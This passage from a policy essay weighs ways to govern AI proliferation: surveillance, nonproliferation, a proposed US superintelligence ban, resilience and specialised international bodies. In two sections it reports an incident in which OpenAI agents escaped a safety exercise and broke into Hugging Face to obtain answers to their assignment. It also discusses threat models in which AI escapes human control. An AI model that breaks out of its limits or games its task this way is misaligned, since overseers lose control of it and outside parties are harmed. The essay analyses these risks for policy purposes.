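| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first |

Falling costs matter most for Type 1 because they increase the number of people who can make the weapon. Suppose one person in a million would use it, though Bostrom thinks the true share is plausibly higher. If 10,000 people can make it, there is about a 1% chance that at least one would use it. If a million can, the chance is 63%, and if 100 million can, about 100 of them would use it.

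How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm it can do. Bostrom doubts that civilisation would be threatened if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, but it certainly would be if the same team could make a germ capable of killing billions in that time.

Making people less violent would reduce the risk of devastation only slightly. If the world has 10,000 potential attackers, and the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold bands between 1 and 10,000, then halving the number of potential attackers cuts the risk by about 7.5% (log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a band, divided by four). This is within the 5% to 10% range that Bostrom suggests.

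Loss of control over AI fits Type 2a better. Bostrom notes that competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Reducing that risk depends much more on an agreement among a few powerful actors than on monitoring the public.

### Surveillance before the danger is visible

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need two things the world lacks: policing good enough to stop almost anyone who begins preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to bind every state. He wants the capacity in place early because treaties take years to negotiate, while the world could have only days or hours of warning. For example, a biologist might publish a paper, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill.

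As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious acts and sends the video to officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

One objection to central control is that surveillance must expand as dangerous capabilities get cheaper. In AI, inspectors who started with data centres would eventually have to check private computers too. Bostrom replies that surveillance is also getting cheaper, as the prices of cameras, storage and automated analysis fall.

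Cheaper cameras don't solve the problem of false alarms. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Human reviewers could clear most of them, but only after looking into their lives. Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The software could meet even that standard without human review only if it wrongly flagged no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

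Bostrom suggests building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a government would otherwise start in a panic. That is possible, but having milder powers has rarely stopped governments from taking emergency ones.

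This objection is very strong against permanent control of a fixed capability but weak against a halt of a year or two on the largest training runs. Permanent control would have to cover cheaper and cheaper machines as they became able to produce the capability, whereas inspectors enforcing a short halt would be monitoring data centres.

### Concentrated power

A body that can impose its will on every state could also do great harm. Bostrom admits that a world government captured by a bad ideology or a special interest might end political progress, since it could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. He proposes that the system operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and that each official see only what the job requires. He does not claim to know whether these safeguards could work in practice.

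His argument also gives less support to an international agency than it seems to. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be enough. Anyone who wants a fair or accountable agency needs further reasons.

The risk of capture depends heavily on how long the agency lasts. A 1% chance each year becomes about 3% over three years and about 40% over fifty. The danger the agency exists to prevent may accumulate the same way, so permanent control is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than a captured agency would do. Nobody has good estimates of either. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than on the current path.

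A monopoly laboratory would be the most dangerous design if captured, because whoever controlled it would have the most capable models and the power to stop anyone else from building them. A captured inspectorate could harass companies and protect its allies, but it would have no models of its own.

### Nonproliferation among rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turned part of this reasoning into a policy proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), to which Toner responded with her case for adaptation buffers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The strategy has three parts: deterring rivals from a reckless bid for dominance, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and staying competitive.

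The nonproliferation proposals borrow from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would record where advanced AI chips go, license their export, and check that buyers still have them. Chips could have features that confirm their location or disable them if someone moves them without permission. Developers would guard model weights like weapons secrets, build safeguards into the models, and limit the most dangerous uses to vetted customers.

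The three men argue that rival states can cooperate without trusting each other because none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons, just as the Cold War superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear arms. This reliance on shared interest is the plan's best feature. The plan needs no world government, and each state could begin with its own chips and companies.

The plan works less well against a state that stays outside it. If one country lets a developer publish the weights of a model that can help make a pandemic virus, terrorists anywhere can download it, however carefully other countries guard their models. Bostrom would treat such a country much like a failed state that shelters pirates, and would have a global institution force it to comply. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely instead on shared interest, which may not be enough when a country gains customers and influence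 by publishing its models. This problem affects both temporary and permanent controls, though a country has less to gain by refusing a short delay.

Toner objects that chip controls against a fixed capability become more invasive and less effective every year, and this objection also applies to the plan. A supporter can reply that even a temporary barrier against mass killing is worth having. Bostrom makes a similar point about biology. When a dangerous method is new, perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it, and screening them could reduce the risk for several years while governments prepare something more lasting.

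Guarding weights and findings can also slow the defence. Bostrom acknowledges the argument that openness lets more people work on countermeasures, and that a government escapes scrutiny when it justifies harsh measures with secret evidence. The American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on the workings of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 partly because it thought secrecy shielded the government from scrutiny. Supporters of secrecy can answer that developers can tell selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That works for a few months, but over decades it would leave out most of the researchers who might have found a defence, and somebody would very likely leak the secret anyway.

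### Loss of control at the frontier

Central control looks more practical if the main danger is that AI systems escape human control. A system able to overpower everyone would presumably have to be more capable than the systems defending against it, so it would probably appear first at one of the few companies with the most compute, where an agency can find it. On this view, a hobbyist who reproduces last year's model is much less of a worry, because that model did not take over.

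Scher and colleagues make a version of this case. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that in other industries governments accept only risks far smaller than a 10% chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. They want states to act before AI can automate its own research, since progress might then take months instead of years. They also warn that waiting makes it more likely that chips will spread and that bottlenecks in their supply will loosen.

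The advantage of the frontier is temporary, though, because the compute needed to build an uncontrollable system would also fall. If such a system takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the small clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could be able to build one in about two to five and a half years. A halt of that length could rely on large data centres being hard to hide. A longer halt would need the research limits in the draft agreement or surveillance of small computers, and would therefore face the objections to permanent control.

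Developers outside a pause would threaten it from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. President Trump describes the contest as a race that decides everything, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Supporters of a halt reply that coming first is no victory if the winner can't control what it has built, but they would still have to convince the governments that expect to control it.

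### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The case for early control reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sanders had cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into the company to find answers to their assignment. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Britain had a bill with the same aim.

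The Act defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

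The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president or Congress that refused to staff the department could prolong the pause indefinitely.

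The bill would separately ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. This ban would also apply to systems used only inside a company. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

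Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems, based on its sponsors' own description of them. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the claim about research some support. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

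The criticism is sound, and falling costs make the problem worse. A limit of 10²⁵ operations covers only large projects, whereas a list of traits covers fixed abilities, which soon become cheap. Kimi K2.5's training run fell below that limit, so a similar American model would escape the pause. But the ban on possession would seem to reach anyone in the United States who had downloaded GLM-5.3, because that model can build working cyberattacks. Enforcing the ban would mean searching private computers for a file. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and its supporters could fairly answer that a ban has to cover the steps towards superintelligence, because banning only the finished system would come too late. But then the traits need measurable thresholds, because nearly any chatbot can deceive somebody.

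Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it might attract Republicans. His proposal is closer to the argument about the frontier, because a few large companies do the most advanced work of this kind. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

Some critics object mainly to the bill's permanence and to the United States acting alone. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and wants an AI agency. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including in the industry, object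 to pausing at home first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

### What builds up during a halt

A pause on large training runs does not stop people from making better chips or finding better methods at a smaller scale. When the pause ends, developers could use all these improvements at once, and a new model might be far more capable than any that testers have seen. If hardware kept improving 1.3-fold a year and methods tenfold, the same budget would buy the equivalent of 169 times as much computing after two years. Without the pause, developers would have made similar gains over a series of models, and testers could have learned from each.

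The actual jump would probably be smaller, because some methods show their value only in large runs and developers would have no new frontier models to distil. Limits on research would reduce it further. If they held the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the gain over two years would be a little under fourfold.

An agency could also end the halt gradually. It could let effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) triple at each step and test the models before allowing the next. Five steps would cover a 169-fold gain. This answers most of the objection to a temporary halt, if the agency still has its authority when the halt ends and can resist companies that want to skip a step.

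A ban meant to be permanent would need a plan for its collapse. Even with the research limits, ten years of improvement would let the same budget do about 800 times as much. A state that then left the agreement could use the whole gain in its first large training run, with no inspectors present.

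## The case for resilience and for several specialised institutions

Because a ban can collapse, some researchers would rather governments invest in resilience, which means accepting that some dangerous AI will spread and reducing the harm it can do. Others want to divide international oversight among several bodies with narrow jobs. Many people hold both views, but neither requires the other. A central agency could pursue resilience, for instance by paying for hospitals' backup systems, and governments could use specialised bodies to enforce strict limits on who gets advanced chips.

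### The argument against nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals can ignore licences, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Toner makes a similar argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply every model, thousands of products share the same weaknesses, much as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff have the access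 that some safety research needs. A government that relies on keeping a model scarce may have few other protections in place when someone leaks the weights.

The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that one breakthrough in cheap training could cause instability if nonproliferation were the main defence. This might happen without a breakthrough, since training already gets much cheaper every year.

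Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of liberty, arguing that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, because forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers.

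They treat open releases and competition among regulators separately, because both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course, but this caution helps little with open releases because nobody can take them back.

Their confidence about loss of control is also questionable. They argue that a company would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, before anyone had trusted them with such decisions. The incident shows that harm can occur before such checks apply, though one incident doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

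Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose all regulation. They think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time, and they call chip export controls a modest step that gains a few months at most. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible measures by where they act on the path to a harm. It divides that path into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps. Adaptation, the paper's term for measures that act on the last three, takes the spread as given. It can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the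 initial harm, or remedy the wider effects.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers, lock them and demand a ransom. The initial harm is the locked computers, and the wider effects are cancelled operations and perhaps deaths.

To **avoid** the attack, police can prosecute such gangs and banks can block their payments. Companies that rent out computing power can check who their heaviest users are. These measures make an attack harder to carry out or less profitable.

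To **defend** against it, the hospital can install security updates, ask staff for a second proof of identity, and keep medical equipment on a separate network from office computers. The attack may still happen, but it is less likely to succeed.

To **remedy** the effects, the hospital can keep offline copies of patient records, practise working on paper and arrange for neighbouring hospitals to take urgent cases. If the gang attacks the power grid instead, backup generators can keep the hospital running.

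A cyberattack on Ireland's health service in 2021, before today's AI models existed, shows why all three matter. A staff member opened an infected spreadsheet in March, and the attackers locked the systems eight weeks later. Better monitoring could have caught them during those weeks. The gang handed over the unlocking key for free within a week of locking the systems, but recovery still took about four months.

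The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If a country's hospitals faced 100 attacks a year, 20% of them succeeded and each successful attack disrupted care for ten days, the disruption would total 200 days. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence halved their success rate and remedy halved the recovery time, the total would fall to 50 × 0.1 × 5, or 25 days.

Cheaper AI could undo this gain. If it let criminals make eight times as many attempts, the total would return to 200 days. The cost of using AI of a given ability has recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, although the number of attacks also depends on how many criminals there are and whether they can collect ransoms. The benefit of a single round of improvements may therefore not last long. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses, put them in place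 and measure the results. They use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep repeating that cycle.

Resilience requires less cooperation from other states than nonproliferation does. A government can protect its hospitals without a treaty, and backups work whether the attacker's model was developed in California or Beijing.

### When one success is too many

Defence works badly against attacks that need to succeed only once. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks will get through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A country can tolerate that for ransomware attacks on hospitals, but not for releases of a virus that could start a pandemic. A remedy may also come too late. A new vaccine, for example, takes months. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI could create risks faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

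Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even with AI, a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. This is a good answer, but these controls are themselves a form of nonproliferation, applied to DNA instead of AI. Controlling DNA may work better than controlling AI, because DNA has become cheaper much more slowly than AI training has. However, screening does not cover a government's own laboratories.

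Loss of control is even harder to remedy. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, but this works only while people still have the power to do so.

### Who pays for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But this means hospitals, power companies and taxpayers pay to protect themselves from products that others profit from. In their 2025 essay, they propose taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and governments could fund hospital security in the same way.

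Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have neglected building resilience. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended. They suspect the reason is partly political. To build resilience, the US government would have to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company by order.

Governments that choose resilience over restrictions but don't fund it end up with neither, and recent American spending on resilience has been mixed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that repair software. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. In 2024, the government's health research agency committed more than $50 million to tools for securing hospital equipment. But in August 2025 the US health department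 began winding down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and the next month the federal government stopped funding a service that warned state and local bodies, including public hospitals, about cyberattacks.

Poor countries are likely to get protection last. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, while many rich countries were offering boosters. Open-weight models could make this gap worse, because attackers can use a new model against a clinic in Malawi on the same day as a clinic in Munich. International funding can narrow the gap. Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, has bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000, and a similar fund could pay for software repairs and backups. Restricting models would give these countries some time, but they would still need the repairs.

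### Certifying governments and regulating suppliers

The argument for specialised institutions starts from the fact that oversight consists of several different jobs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed plans. It proposes an organisation that would certify national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits aviation authorities, and leave those regulators to inspect companies.

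Certification would matter because member states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or whose makers used such AI, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To stay certified, a country would have to enforce these bans. Members would not need to agree on a punishment each time someone broke the rules, because it would already be in their national laws.

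The plan would also protect commercial secrets better than an international inspectorate, since each country's own officials would examine its companies. Poor countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. Aviation offers a precedent for outside help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found safety problems, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

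Open-weight models make the trade bans harder to enforce. Anysphere built a programming tool on a Chinese model and disclosed this only later, and a customs officer would have had no way to tell. The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by running it there.

Certifiers would also have to avoid rewarding paperwork. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns that certificates can become merely symbolic, or that a scheme can miss its own goals. The paper is about certifying AI systems and organisations, but its advice to emphasise lasting criteria and update technical ones also suits the certification of countries. For example, whether a regulator can stop a release will still be a useful criterion when any FLOP threshold is out of date.

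Trager and colleagues would also regulate suppliers of computing power. For example, data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, and their operators would have to account for their chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are only illustrations, but together they leave a gap. A thousand H100s running at half capacity could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so a developer could do the training at a data centre just small enough to be exempt, whose operator would not have to check for a licence. As training gets cheaper, the limit for data centres would have to fall along with the limit for models.

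### Sharing incidents and tests

Incident reporting and joint testing depend much less on a chokepoint. If ten countries each see one instance of a new kind of AI failure a year, and investigators need three instances to recognise the pattern, pooling their reports cuts the time needed from about three years to less than four months.

Reporting still needs laws that require companies to report incidents and that protect employees who do so. Companies would bear most of the cost of investigating, and governments would pay for a shared database. Existing public databases rely largely on news stories, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a biased sample. Even a good reporting system would miss many attacks that use downloaded models, because no developer is monitoring their use and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Reporting also does nothing to prevent the first disaster of a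 given kind.

Joint testing measures directly what a model can do, so it remains useful when a capability needs less compute. Governments have begun to build an institution for it. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of testing institutes set up in 2024 now has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member. The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026.

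Sharing methods does not give testers a right to see unreleased models. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues noted that Britain's institute had not been able to test models before release, reportedly in part because AI companies found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries. A joint application could remove that excuse, but access still depends partly on goodwill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, completed in August 2026, is voluntary.

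### Moving the controls into chips

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may reduce safety. He points out that most countries cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI uses. He expects that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers that regulators can't see.

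His evidence for this is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a 2025 survey suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade rules, but neither involves a restriction on open models, and a restriction may still slow many people even if others evade it.

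Gomes would allow open models and put the controls in the hardware. New chips would produce signed records of what they had run, a process called attestation, and a multilateral body would check the records. Large training runs would leave a log, the most capable models would run only on approved machines, and chips would have to report regularly or lose some of their functions. Development banks and dedicated funds could pay for the first projects in poorer countries, and regional bodies such as the African Union could check the records. Several parties would have to approve any order to shut chips down, so that no government acting alone could use the system to silence its critics.

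The plan needs chipmakers to cooperate, and older chips would stay outside it for years. Gomes also leaves two problems unresolved. He criticises European law because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to trigger the law's rules, but a log of large training runs would miss such changes for the same reason. A model that runs only on approved machines is also no longer open in the usual sense, so his system might keep smaller models open while ending open releases at the frontier.

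Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, starts from the same trend but is more willing to restrict access. He contrasts "Big Compute", in which powerful models need large, visible data centres, with "Proliferation", in which developers build small or hidden models, improve existing ones, spread training over many machines and publish the weights. He cites a forecast that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At a catch-up rate of 10, with hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, the same fall would take less than three years.

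Kembery therefore wants governments to protect algorithms and data as well as chips, and to oversee scattered computing. Companies would pay for much of the security, and states would need new powers over researchers and small data centres. These controls could slow theft and copying, but they could not recall methods or weights already published. Kembery warns that the controls could also concentrate power. He still supports nonproliferation, even though he doubts compute thresholds.

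| Task | What states must do | Who would probably pay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying regulators | Pass matching laws and block trade with uncertified countries | Member states, and companies through compliance costs | Military AI and open models hidden inside products |
| Rules for computing suppliers | License data centres | Operators and their customers | Small clusters and private computers |
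| Incident reporting | Require reports and protect whistleblowers | Companies and governments | First disasters and attacks nobody traces to AI |
| Joint testing | Fund institutes and secure access to models | Governments | Models that developers withhold |
| Chip attestation | Require it in new chips and share control | Chip buyers, with aid for poorer countries | Old chips and small changes to models |

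### Gaps between institutions

Dividing the work can leave some of it undone. A 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, raises the question of whether conflicting standards will deepen inequality and leave risky AI unchecked. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the jurisdictions it covers regulate much the same subjects but already disagree on nearly everything else, including which models their rules cover. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The number of forums is also a burden. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023, updated 2026) describes how groups with limited time and staff have to choose which forums to attend, a problem that small countries share.

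Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has proposed shared frameworks for mapping who does what. Such a map can show that nobody is testing a certain kind of model, but some government still has to test it.

Companies may also seek out the most lenient overseer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies or by assessors they choose. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies have been working on their own standards body.

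Having several overseers can make oversight stricter or weaker, depending on whether a company needs approval from all of them or only one. Suppose three testers each have a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. If a model must pass all three, the chance that at least one catches the problem is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If the model needs only one pass and the company can try each tester in turn, the model is stopped only when all three spot the problem, and the chance of that is about 22% (0.6³). The competition among regulators that Narayanan and Kapoor favour therefore improves safety only under the first rule. Shared testing methods would reduce the benefit, because testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

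A single agency would avoid some of these gaps, but creating one would require far more agreement. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new body to set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Yet four of those six already belong to the testing network, probably because sharing methods commits them to much less than a new supervisory body would. A narrow institution could also add duties later.

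China and India are in neither group. Members of the network can test Chinese models that are already on sale, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but they have no regular way to examine models before they go on sale. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the United States and China began a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026. Exchanging test results would be a modest first task for that dialogue.
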